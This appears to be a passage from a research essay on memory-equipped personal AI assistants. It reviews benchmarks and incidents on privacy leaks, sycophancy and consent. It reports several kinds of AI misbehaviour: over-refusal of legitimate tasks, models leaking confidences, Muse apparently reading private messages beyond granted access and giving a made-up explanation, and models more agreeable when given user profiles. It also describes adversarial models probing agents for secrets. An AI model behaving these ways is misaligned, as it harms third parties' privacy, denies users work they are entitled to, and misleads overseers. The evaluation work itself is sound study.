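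The assistant trained on these scores at the end of each simulated day. Its average score rose from 2.2 to about 3.3, and the share of its recommendations that earned at least three of the four points rose from 51% to 72%. Three points counted as a success, even if the missing point was the one for safety. The assistant also learned to make fewer recommendations, going from 24 an hour, the most its schedule allowed, to about six. Some of the simulated people host friends for dinner or games, but none of the four points covers how a recommendation affects those friends.

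*π-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 100 office tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each user's opening request leaves out some requirements, such as a file format agreed in an earlier session. The proactivity score is the share of these requirements that the agent either meets without being told or learns by asking a specific question. The completeness score measures how much of a checklist the finished work satisfies. Nine models scored between 43% and 67% on proactivity and between 52% and 68% on completeness.

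Memory helped proactivity more than completeness. When the researchers removed the related earlier sessions, the proactivity score fell by 9.5 points on average and the completeness score by only 2.5. But the proactivity score gives equal credit for acting and asking, so an agent that guesses correctly scores no higher for checking first. The researchers warn that an agent that infers too much may act beyond the user's intent or expose private information, but neither score measures harm to other people.

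*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, November 2026) describes Coco, an assistant that watches the user's screen, decides when to offer help and learns from the reaction. Ten people used it for a week. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or a dismissal as a false alarm, and a direct request while Coco was silent as a missed opportunity. An approximate F1 score based on these counts rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten participants had received no helpful suggestion on the first day. The count of missed opportunities is probably too low, because people can want help without asking for it.

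Shao and colleagues also built a larger test from recordings of computer tasks, with a model judging when each of four invented users would want help. For the model later used in the human study, adaptation raised the best F1 score from 0.19 to 0.48. They call the increase in false alarms slight, but for this model the rate rose from 5% to 25%. Both increases were the largest among the three models tested.

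None of these three evaluations measures effects on anyone except the user. If Coco suggested leaving Priya off the list and Maya, still angry, gave it a thumbs-up, the study would count the suggestion as correct and Coco would learn to make similar ones. Hu and colleagues' test of 200 scenarios has the same limit. They report that their agent reduced the user's effort by 11.7%, and the downsides it weighs are interruption, computing and false statements.

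Newer tests partly account for other people. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests whether assistants that see from the user's point of view can identify who an action would affect and how. A model earns one point for naming the right person or group, two for explaining how the harm would come about and two for the consequence. The score measures whether the model understands a harm, but not whether it avoids one. *HALO* (2026), a benchmark of proactive agents, includes consent earlier, during scenario selection, when a reviewing model checks that the likely help is proportionate to the agent's authority, the consent it has and how easily someone could reverse the action.

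### Advice about a quarrel

Answers can do harm too, and an assistant rarely asks permission before letting a stored entry influence one. A stored profile may make a model more likely to take the user's side. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from each of 38 students. They gave five models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong.

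The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversations, or with a short profile drawn from those conversations. An answer counted as too agreeable only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Too agreeable with no background | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
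| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

For the first three models, full conversations had an effect of between 2 and 12 points, much smaller than that of profiles. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information in it. Unrelated conversations also made some models more agreeable, by up to 15 points in Llama, so some of the effect comes from having more text in the context window.

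GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The participants were all students, and the researchers built the profiles themselves because they could not test the memory features of commercial products. Companies have also released newer models since the study. The results for GPT 5.1 suggest the effect is avoidable. Even so, the conflicts were about ordinary matters such as travel and traditions, which makes the study more relevant to Maya than most tests of agreeableness.

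Suppose Maya asks, "Was I wrong to shout at Priya about the money?" The profile contains Maya's complaints and nothing from Priya. An agreeable model could tell Maya that her anger was understandable and that she should keep her distance. If she followed this advice, the sisters would talk less, and the assistant would have more evidence for labelling them "estranged". This loop is a risk to look for, but the study did not test whether such advice changes what people do.

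The software could answer the question twice, once with the profile and once without, and check whether the verdict changes. Jain and colleagues propose a similar comparison and suggest showing users which memories influenced an answer. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, MIT's account of the study, also suggests letting people turn personalization down during long conversations. For questions about who was wrong, leaving out the entries about the quarrel may be the simplest protection, though the assistant would also lose anything in them that favored Priya.

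### When a guess about identity changes an answer

A model can infer something about a user and still give the same answer. Small, informal experiments in 2026 tested this with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. One simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same question about salary. Gemini estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, but its advice differed by about 2% ($147,500 and $145,000). Claude showed a similar pattern.

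Names also made little difference to practical advice. In stories, the models gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. But when users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both.

On questions of taste, though, recommendations varied with how the user came across. The models recommended more romance when a request for a book included emojis and a cheerful greeting, and more science fiction and thrillers when the request was blunt. For travel, users who seemed feminine got more suggestions about safety and wellness, while those who seemed masculine got more about adventure and nightlife. The models may have been responding to the cheerful tone itself as well as to a guess about gender.

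One explanation is that training has taught the models to set such guesses aside when using them would look like discrimination, but to use them when it would look like personalization. If so, the models are less likely to set a guess aside in Maya's case, because guest lists, gifts and the tone of a message look like matters of taste, even though a wrong guess about any of them can hurt someone. The experiments varied the user's apparent identity, not their relationships, so nobody yet knows whether "estranged" affects a guest list as easily as an emoji affects a reading list.

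### The cost of holding back

An assistant that asks about everything gives the work back to the user. If Maya has to confirm every name, dish and chair for the party, she may as well plan it herself. Li and colleagues found that models can recognize cases that need a question, but often intervene even when a justified action is already available. If so, adding D to every decision would make this common fault worse.

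Doing nothing can also hurt people. *ATBench* (2026) lists inaction and missed opportunities among the harms from agents, alongside damage to reputations and relationships. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on ordinary computer tasks that involve a danger, such as an allergy or a drug interaction, which the agent can detect only by combining two harmless-looking facts. According to its title, the agents "know the harm" and "commit it anyway".

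Suppose one guest's email hints at a nut allergy and the caterer's menu includes a nut sauce. If changing the sauce needlessly does 0.5 units of harm and preventing a reaction does 10 units of good, the change is worth making when the probability of an allergy is above 0.5 / 10.5, or about 5%. An assistant that required 90% confidence before using any inference about another person would leave the sauce on the menu.

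The person described can benefit from a correct inference as well as be harmed by a wrong one. If H is that person's benefit when the inference is right, the threshold becomes (C + D) / (B + H + C + D). Suppose the assistant suspects that Tom has stopped drinking and suggests a café instead of a wine bar for the friends' next evening. A wrong guess would give Maya a slightly duller evening and do Tom almost no harm, so let C be 1 and D be 0. If B is 1 and H is 8, the threshold is 0.1. The low threshold applies only to suggesting the café, because telling the friends the reason would be a separate action with its own risk to Tom.

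Models also ask too little, so the evidence does not support simply making assistants bolder. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one test where ten models asked for clarification too rarely, especially late in a conversation, and another where agents invented missing details instead of asking. It therefore pairs cases where an agent should act with similar cases where it should not, so that an agent can't do well by always acting or always refusing.

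Better judgment may make an assistant both more faithful to its user and less intrusive. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) separates the questions a personal agent must ask from those it should not. Among 17 openly available models, the ones that served their users most faithfully were also the least intrusive.

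## Keeping information within the relationship it came from

Tom applies for a promotion and names Maya as a reference. When his manager emails her to ask whether he is reliable, Maya asks her assistant to write a warm reply. The assistant searches her messages for Tom's name and finds a private message from Dev: "Tom was drunk again on Saturday, please don't say anything." It drafts: "Despite his struggles with alcohol, Tom has never let me down." Maya asked for the email, and the sentence may well be true, but it does harm because Tom's manager will read it.

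### The five parts of a flow

Contextual integrity, the theory behind the privacy check in General User Models, explains what is wrong with the draft. Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) ties privacy to the norms of particular settings, which cover what information is appropriate there and how people may pass it on. Zimmer's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) gives the example of patients, who share details of their physical condition with a doctor but not their salary. *Privacy*, from the social research book *Bit by Bit*, adds that many people would not mind their doctor sending their health records to another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. It quotes Nissenbaum's later view that privacy is a right to "appropriate flow of personal information", not to secrecy or control.

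In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum says that norms about information have five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information is shared, such as "in confidence" or "because the law requires it". Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* recommends testing a flow of information by identifying the social setting and then describing the flow by these parameters. One can then compare the flow with what people in that setting expect.

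| Parameter | Dev's message | The draft to Tom's manager | The memory entry "Tom drinks heavily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Tom | Tom | Tom |
| Sender | Dev | Maya, through her assistant | Missing |
| Recipient | Maya | Tom's manager | Missing |
| Type of information | Drinking | Drinking | Drinking |
| Condition of transfer | In confidence between friends | In a reference the employer may act on | Missing |

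Only the subject and the type of information stay the same. Friends may confide in each other about another friend they are worried about. A reference is supposed to describe how someone works, and Tom named Maya on that understanding. The draft would breach both sets of expectations even if the manager already had suspicions.

Nissenbaum presents the theory as a way to find what a new practice disrupts and to judge whether to accept the disruption, so departing from a norm isn't always wrong. If Tom drove a school bus, Maya might decide that his employer had to know. But that would be a serious decision, and an assistant should not make it for her in a friendly email.

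The theory doesn't favor withholding information either. If Tom collapsed at dinner, a paramedic would need to know about his drinking, and an assistant that left it out of Maya's emergency message would also fail him.

### What pooling removes

Before Maya had an assistant, Dev's message was in a chat and the manager's email was in a separate account. Only Maya could carry information between them, and she knew what Dev expected of her. According to Nissenbaum (2007), contextual integrity starts from the idea that people don't act merely as individuals in an "undifferentiated social world". An assistant that pools all of Maya's messages comes close to creating such a world, because it puts Dev's message and the manager's email in the same place.

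When the software condenses Dev's message into "Tom drinks heavily", it drops three of the five parameters, as the last column of the table shows. The model writing the reference then can't check the flow against any norm without guessing where the entry came from. The search makes this worse because it looks for related text, and a message about Tom being drunk is related to a question about his reliability. The search is therefore likely to find the secret when it would do the most harm.

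Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues used CIMemories, a benchmark described below, to test what happens as a model's record of a user grows. They kept the number of facts a task needed constant and added facts that the model should withhold. GPT-5 disclosed steadily more of the facts it should have withheld, but no more of those the task needed. Most such tests give the model its memories as a flat list, as *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out, and few studies had examined the effect of grouping them by area of life.

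Complete separation would also prevent useful sharing. To plan a dinner, an assistant has to tell the restaurant about a friend's allergy that it learned of in a private chat. The software could store the missing details about where each entry came from, but the model would still have to use them well.

### Secrets in one-to-one conversations

*PRIVACYBENCH* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants much like Maya's. Language models generated four communities with 48 people and about 32,000 documents, including chats, emails, blog posts and purchase histories. Some documents contained secrets, each with a list of the people allowed to know it. The assistant searched one person's documents and replied to contacts in that person's voice. Another model played a contact and tried for up to ten turns to learn a secret, by asking directly or by steering the conversation toward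 it.

Without explicit safeguards, the assistants revealed a secret to the wrong person in 15.80% of conversations. An instruction to protect secrets reduced this to 5.12%. The paper's results for individual models average slightly higher, at about 16% and 6%. Only complete disclosures counted, so the figures may exclude hints like "despite his struggles".

The instruction had almost no effect on what the search retrieved. In about 62% of turns with someone who was not supposed to know a secret, the search still retrieved a document containing one. The secret then stayed private only if the model left it out of its reply, which some models did less reliably than others. With direct questions, the instruction cut Llama 4 Maverick's leak rate from 18.7% to 0.5%, but Kimi K2's rose from 14.6% to 18.1%.

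Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also counted excessive secrecy, when an assistant withheld a secret from someone who was allowed to know it. This happened in 35.75% of the relevant conversations without the instruction and 27.80% with it. The assistants also told some secrets to people who weren't allowed to know them. Encouragingly, both errors were less common with the instruction, although GPT-5 Nano became more secretive.

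### Small leaks over many errands

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, tests what happens as a user gives an assistant more and more tasks. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 personal facts and roughly 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. The model received all the facts with every task. On average, a task needed about seven of them, and about 84 were clearly out of place. GPT-5 judged which facts belonged in each task while playing three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and the researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed.

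Each model attempted each task five times. The main measure is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Facts revealed in the wrong task | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
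| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The examples include a divorce case number sent to a benefits office and a borrower's weight loss mentioned to a loan officer. Usually, though, the models picked a relevant subject and then included too much detail.

With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had revealed only 0.1% of the facts after one task but 9.6% after 40. Repeating each task five times raised this to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time. Rare mistakes add up quickly. If each message has an independent probability p of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of n messages reveals it is:

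1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the assistant had a 1% chance of revealing Tom's drinking in each message, it would have a 33% chance of revealing it at least once in 40 messages. A leak rate that looks acceptable for one email can therefore be too high for an assistant that writes every day.

Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's leaks, but the model also left out more of what the tasks needed. Training may work better. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a small Qwen model below 5% on the same measure after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained model. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that training a model to be more helpful can make it volunteer private memories, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

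### Group chats

A message to a group has to suit everyone in it. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) includes 562 workplace group chats in which an assistant speaks for one employee and has notes from that employee's private conversations. Each chat ends with a reasonable question, such as who can take an extra shift. A good answer takes the employee's constraints into account without giving the reason for them. For example, the assistant might say that the employee can't work late but not mention their illness.

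To compare groups with private conversations, the researchers gave each model the same material in both settings, along with a note about who should not receive the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% of private replies and 26.7% of group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.9% and 23.5%. Four of the five small models also did worse in groups. Without the note, GPT-5.5 and Gemini leaked much more often, while the small models' rates changed little:

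| Model | Leaks with no defense | Useful answers | Leaks with a strict instruction | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.0% | 82.0% | 9.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 74.9% | 9.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.5% | 81.1% | 51.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.3% | 67.3% | 54.4% | 63.7% |

Another defense made the models reason step by step about the disclosure. It reduced GPT-5.5's leak rate to 12.9%, and 71.9% of its answers were still useful. It helped the small models more than the strict instruction did, but they still leaked in 22% to 40% of chats.

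Ruzzetti and colleagues then asked the models simpler questions about the same chats. The small Llama models often failed to identify who was present. GPT-5.5 and Gemini could often identify who was present and what was private, but still disclosed the private information. An assistant's ability to explain a norm is therefore weak evidence that it will follow the norm during another task.

The chats are synthetic and all set in workplaces, where roles are fairly clear. Families and groups of friends have less explicit norms, so Maya's assistant might do worse in her group chat than in a meeting. But the scoring may overcount leaks, because it treated any disclosure of private information as one, while a real user might be happy to tell colleagues about a bad back.

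### Assistants that deal with each other

Maya might have one agent for her health and another for her social life, and both might talk to her friends' agents. AgentSocialBench, a benchmark by Wang and Jiang (2026), tests eight models in more than 300 scenarios with this kind of setup. In one, a woman having chemotherapy wants to join a group hike. Her health agent has to tell her social agent that she needs a short, shaded trail, but it should not reveal the reason.

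Leaks were most common when one user's own agents passed information between areas of that user's life. With no privacy instructions, the models revealed between 40% (GPT-5 Mini) and 67% (Kimi K2.5) of the private items in these cases, counting hints as well as full disclosures. The rate was 14% to 29% when different users' agents interacted. Models seem to detect boundaries between people more easily than boundaries within one person's life. Pooling removes these internal boundaries, including the one between Maya's friends and her professional contacts.

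Wang and Jiang's privacy instructions gave the agents approved vague phrases, such as "health considerations", to use in place of a diagnosis. Full disclosures fell sharply, but in some settings the agents started hinting at subjects they would not otherwise have mentioned. Across scenarios with several parties, total leakage rose from 11% to 13%. Part of that rise may depend on the scoring, which in the hiking example accepts "health considerations that limit activity intensity" but counts "medical reasons for needing lighter activity" as a partial leak. Still, in the reference for Tom, "despite some personal difficulties" avoids the word "alcohol" but gives the manager reason to wonder, and it would be better to leave the subject out.

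In another group of scenarios, the agents had a label for each contact (close, friend, acquaintance or stranger) and sharing rules for each label. Every model followed these rules almost perfectly. The contrast suggests that models handle stated boundaries much better than boundaries they have to infer.

### Loyalty under pressure

The person an assistant talks to on the user's behalf may want something from the user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests agents that represent a user in conversations with another model, which probes, flatters or invents deadlines. An agent selling a car, for example, has the lowest price the owner will accept and must keep it from the buyer. The test has 75 cases, and the main comparison of 13 models uses 36 of them. An agent fails if it reveals something private, gives in to pressure, weakens the user's position or refuses a legitimate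 request.

Nine models, including Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and several versions of Gemini, failed in fewer than 20% of runs. GPT-5 failed in 71% and Qwen3.5 27B in 75%, mostly because they refused tasks they should have done, such as summarizing the user's own notes. These two and GPT-5 Mini together leaked in only 3% of runs, so they would have ranked among the best in a test that counted only leaks.

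Li and Shi wrote seven rules for the agents, such as treating the other party as a stranger and declining without naming what is being withheld. The rules sometimes made an agent mistake its own user for the stranger. This happened in nine of 12 cases chosen to provoke the error, but labelling each message with who would read the reply reduced that to three. Neither the rules nor further training produced a model with low rates of both leaks and refusals, and Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is probably structural. That may be too strong, because they tried a limited set of methods, and in PrivacyBench a simple instruction reduced both errors on average.

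An agent can also be loyal to its user without respecting a norm. If gossip about Tom would make Maya's email more engaging, an agent that is perfectly loyal to her has no reason to leave it out. Most of the evidence in this section concerns users' own secrets, though Li and Shi include some cases about other people's confidences, such as a witness's agent that should not name the other witnesses. It is much less clear how well assistants keep secrets about the people in a user's life.

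### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have not been consistently better. GPT-5 leaked more than the older GPT-4o in CIMemories, though it also included more of what the tasks needed. GPT-5.5 leaked more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in MuPPET when neither had a defense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50% on leaks between areas of life in AgentSocialBench, close to Sonnet 4.5's 52%. Li and Shi found that the newer Qwen model refused far more often than an older one.

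In CIMemories, a Qwen model that reasoned before answering leaked less than a similar one that did not, with little loss of completeness. Increasing model size also helped, but the gains leveled off. None of these tests covers the leading models released since the summer of 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Still, the trade-off between leaks and usefulness has appeared in enough models that developers should test for it in each new one.

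### EP-Mem: trust levels, categories and exceptions

The instructions above leave the model to judge each disclosure. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EP-Mem*, move much of that judgment into rules that the user sets beforehand. EP-Mem adds a layer to an existing memory system, and it would handle Tom's secret in these steps:

1. Maya gives each contact a trust level. Level 0 is Maya alone, and higher numbers mean less trust. Levels can have separate branches for private life and work, so a close friend and a close colleague need not see the same things.
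2. She sets up categories of information, such as "friends' health", and links each to the level that may see it. A category can span several levels.
3. When the system saves an event, a language model assigns it to a category. Anything that fits no category goes to level 0.
4. The model also looks for exceptions. Someone who took part in an event may go on its allow list, and someone from whom a speaker wants to keep it goes on its block list.
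5. When a message to Tom's manager comes up, the system works out who may see each fact:

   permitted audience = (default audience + allow list) − block list

A block overrides a permission. An answer that combines several facts can go only to people who are allowed to see all of them. A model then writes the reply from the permitted facts and leaves out the rest or makes it less specific. If nothing relevant is permitted, it politely changes the subject.

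The manager is not in the default audience for "friends' health", so the model writing the reference would not receive Dev's message. Withholding it addresses the weakness PrivacyBench found, which was that the search kept passing secrets to the model.

Sun and colleagues tested EP-Mem on ten invented life stories set in China, each covering 7 to 18 months of chats, posts and announcements. It assigned the right privacy level to 94 of 100 events. On 50 questions about who could know what, it answered exactly right 68% of the time, compared with 22% for the same model reading the full story without EP-Mem. That comparison overstates the improvement in judgment, because the unaided model's reasoning was often better than its final answer. When the researchers also scored the reasoning, the unaided model reached 48% and EP-Mem stayed at 68%.

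Another test had the system answer the same questions for different people. A model given the relevant conversations and a simple prompt disclosed something off limits in 73.8% of answers, compared with 18.0% with EP-Mem and 13.6% after the system had adapted its instructions to each user's habits. The answers remained nearly as informative. But the researchers supplied the relevant conversations for these tests because the memory systems could not find them reliably, so a product that had to find them itself would probably do worse.

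EP-Mem also handles the rule among Tom's friends poorly. They all know that he drinks, so a system based on who is allowed to know would let the assistant mention it in the group chat. The rule restricts what people say in front of each other, but EP-Mem splits group chats into two-person conversations before storing them. Maya could add an exception for the whole group, but she would first have to state the unspoken rule.

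### Does respecting norms require a record of relationships?

EP-Mem protects Tom only because it has a list of whom Maya trusts. This points to a general difficulty:

1. To respect norms about information, an assistant has to know the relationships they depend on.
2. To know those relationships, it has to record them.
3. A record of relationships is itself a privacy risk.

If all three are true, an assistant can protect privacy in one way only by endangering it in another.

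The claim about knowledge applies to sharing well, but much less to avoiding the worst leaks. A simple rule such as "nothing about a friend's health goes to anyone's employer" would have stopped the draft about Tom. To apply it, the assistant needs to know that Tom is a friend and that the email comes from his manager, which the email's signature would probably show. It doesn't need to judge how close Maya and Tom are. The conclusion of *SovereignPA-Bench* also supports simple rules. A simple rule-based agent outperformed the language-model agents, and neither a checklist nor a firewall narrowed the gap much.

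Cruder rules fail more often, though. Sun and colleagues tried giving the model only conversations in which the recipient had taken part, and it still disclosed something off limits in 47.7% of answers. In a small test on two CIMemories profiles, they found that filtering memories without the user's preset policy left violations at 31.8% but completeness at only 35.7%. Adding the policy raised completeness to 59.2% and violations to 46.5%. In that test, knowledge of the user's relationships mainly helped the assistant share what it should. An assistant without it could keep Tom's secret from his employer, but might also withhold information about their mother's medication from Priya.

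Most of the useful knowledge is labels and roles, such as "Tom's manager" or "handles their mother's care". Wang and Jiang's agents needed only four levels of closeness to follow their sharing rules. An inference like "estranged" is harder to get right and adds little here, because Priya still needs to know about the medication even if she and Maya aren't speaking.

Instead of recording relationships and norms, the assistant could ask Maya, "This draft mentions Tom's drinking. Should his manager know?" It would only have to notice that a sensitive fact about someone was going to a new person. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, criticizes privacy rules that rely on notice and consent because they assume people can understand everything relevant when they choose. That objection is weaker here because Maya understands Tom's situation far better than she understands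 a website's data practices. The greater problem is that the assistant must either ask again for every email or save her answers, which would create the kind of record that asking was meant to avoid.

That record could at least be small and in Maya's own words. Sun and colleagues argue that only users can define their relationships, and that they need detailed rules for only a few close ones. An assistant could instead infer a relationship only when needed and then discard the result. But to infer it, the assistant would need Maya's old messages, which reveal more than any list of labels.

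There is fairly strong evidence that records are risky. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) used two invented users to audit ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. The products stored many kinds of information, including family and relationship details. The memory that users could see contained about 20% less than the products had stored, and all five products still revealed some information after the researchers had deleted it. Maya may therefore be unable to inspect or erase everything her assistant has recorded about Tom.

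Keeping the record on her own device would make it harder for the company to read, but it would not stop the assistant from disclosing it. The small models that people often choose for private, local use leaked most often in MuPPET, in 58% to 69% of group chats when they had no defense. A better arrangement might store the record locally and have ordinary software apply the sharing rules before any text reaches a larger model. EP-Mem's final permission step would suit this because it applies fixed rules after a model has labeled the facts.

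The record's wording matters as much as its location. "Never tell Tom's manager about his drinking" protects Tom from a careless email, but anyone who reads the entry learns the secret and who would be interested in it. The general rule about friends and employers protects him nearly as well without mentioning him. However, Dev's original message is still in the chat, and the general rule can't express the friends' own rule, which applies only to Tom.

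## Consent of the user and of the people described

When Maya set up her assistant, she turned on its memory and connected her inbox. She probably expected it to remember her mother's birthday and her own dislike of early flights. She is less likely to have expected the entry "Maya and Priya are estranged", which she never typed, and Priya never agreed to let the assistant record anything about her.

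### What agreeing to "memory" covers

Maya has arguably permitted the assistant to draw conclusions, since that is much of why she wants a proactive one. An assistant that only repeated her own words could not warn her that a dinner clashes with her mother's treatment, and she would soon tire of approving every small deduction.

But permission normally extends only to what a person could foresee when giving it. Maya could foresee that software with access to her calendar would work out that she is busy on Thursday. To infer "estranged", the model must combine an angry message with general knowledge of how families behave. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to separate memory, which restates what the user wrote, from inference, which goes beyond it. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a short email requesting sick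 leave, and the model can guess her position at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health.

Many people also misunderstand what they are agreeing to. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data, where strangers might come across them. Someone who believes that memory ends with the conversation has not knowingly agreed to a lasting record, let alone to conclusions drawn from it months later. The participants wanted the software to ask for explicit consent when it creates a memory, and wanted direct control over what it infers. But in Dash and colleagues' study, ChatGPT created nearly all the memory entries without the user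 asking.

An assistant can give consent in its user's place. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) studies browsing agents that answer websites' cookie notices without the user knowing there was a decision to make. If Maya's assistant accepts tracking on a florist's website, the site records her consent even though she never made the choice.

### Which inferences people accept

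Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a model could infer from their chat histories. Their software, adapted from General User Models, linked every conclusion to the messages behind it. In each of six categories, such as interests, goals and relationships, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the software added the most sensitive of the rest. One participant had only one relationship inference, so the group rated 215 inferences.

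Most participants were more curious than upset. On average, they rated their comfort with the inferences 4.0 out of 5, and they judged 77% of them accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference, but she had not expected the system to reach it from her conversations.

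Participants did not find every accurate inference acceptable. They rated 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate as not useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Others objected when the software treated a pasted job description, or a message from someone who shared their account, as information about themselves.

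Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference:

| Average comfort, out of 5 | AI platform, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target ads | Outside tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

People were least willing to share inferences about relationships, which are the kind a holistic user model adds. The last column is harder to apply to Muse, because Meta both runs the platform and provides the agent that acts. The study paired each recipient with only one use, so it cannot show whether people would object to the platform acting on an inference.

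Participants wanted to accept or reject each conclusion when the software first drew it, and to be able to correct it, restrict its use or let it expire later. They also wanted to approve each outside recipient and purpose separately. Maya might keep "Priya handles their mother's care" for planning family matters, reject the label "estranged" and let the complaint of 14 May expire after a week. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that so many decisions could become a burden.

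The study's sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' software, not from ChatGPT's own records. Only the users rated them, so the roughly 35 ratings of relationship inferences include none from the other person in the relationship.

### The dispute over Muse and private messages

Permission to read messages is separate from permission to infer things from them, and an incident in September 2026 showed how unclear permission can be. Jason Aten, a columnist for the magazine Inc., was talking with a podcast co-host about the new iPhones. According to Aten's account, quoted in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse then sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also flagged a message from his editor about a Monday deadline.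 Aten wrote, "I never gave it permission to read my messages", and remembered explicitly refusing access.

Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without consent. Reece (2026), a Mac developer, then tested two ways it might have done so and described the tests in *Muse privacy and trust*. Reece wrote code that tried to open the Mac's message database, but the operating system blocked it because the program lacked Full Disk Access permission. Reece also tried to reach the database by controlling another program, but this produced a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably cannot read the database without permission. But Reece also thought that Muse had made up its first explanation, that it had read Aten's notifications, so Muse's own account is poor evidence either way.

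Later reporting described other routes. On 18 November, Reuters published tests it had run with help from staff at Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and from the AI Now Institute. As summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026), Muse retrieved Signal messages on Android phones through its access to notifications, although nobody had connected Signal to it. The same requests failed on iPhones. On Macs, the route was through accessibility features, which Apple said it had since restricted. Reece's tests did not cover the Mac route. It might explain what happened to Aten, but nobody seems to have confirmed this.

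*This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes a Meta employee's report that Muse had reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. Muse did not have to break Signal's encryption, because Signal must decrypt a message to show it to the recipient. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that internal posts at Meta also described Muse posting bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

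Meta's answer and Aten's complaint could both be true. A user may tap "allow" for notifications, refuse access to messages, and not realize that the notifications contain the messages. Meta would then have a record of permission, but the user would not have made an informed choice. A setup screen could prevent this by stating the consequence: "Muse will be able to read messages from any app that shows them in a notification."

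Aten's co-host and editor had written some of the messages too. Even if Aten had agreed to everything, neither of them had.

### Is telling an assistant like confiding in a friend?

Perhaps nobody needs Priya's agreement, because people talk about each other all the time without asking. A defender of the assistant could argue as follows:

1. People may tell a friend what they know about other people.
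2. Telling an assistant is like telling a friend.
3. A friend may draw conclusions from what she hears.
4. So an assistant may draw conclusions from what a user tells it.

The claim about friends is mostly right. Maya could not get advice about the $800 without mentioning Priya, and a rule against discussing absent relatives would keep people from getting help with their troubles. But Dev asked Maya not to say anything about Tom's Saturday, so she should not tell even a close friend about it. Connecting her inbox also differs from ordinary confiding, because she hands over years of emails from other people, most of which she has forgotten.

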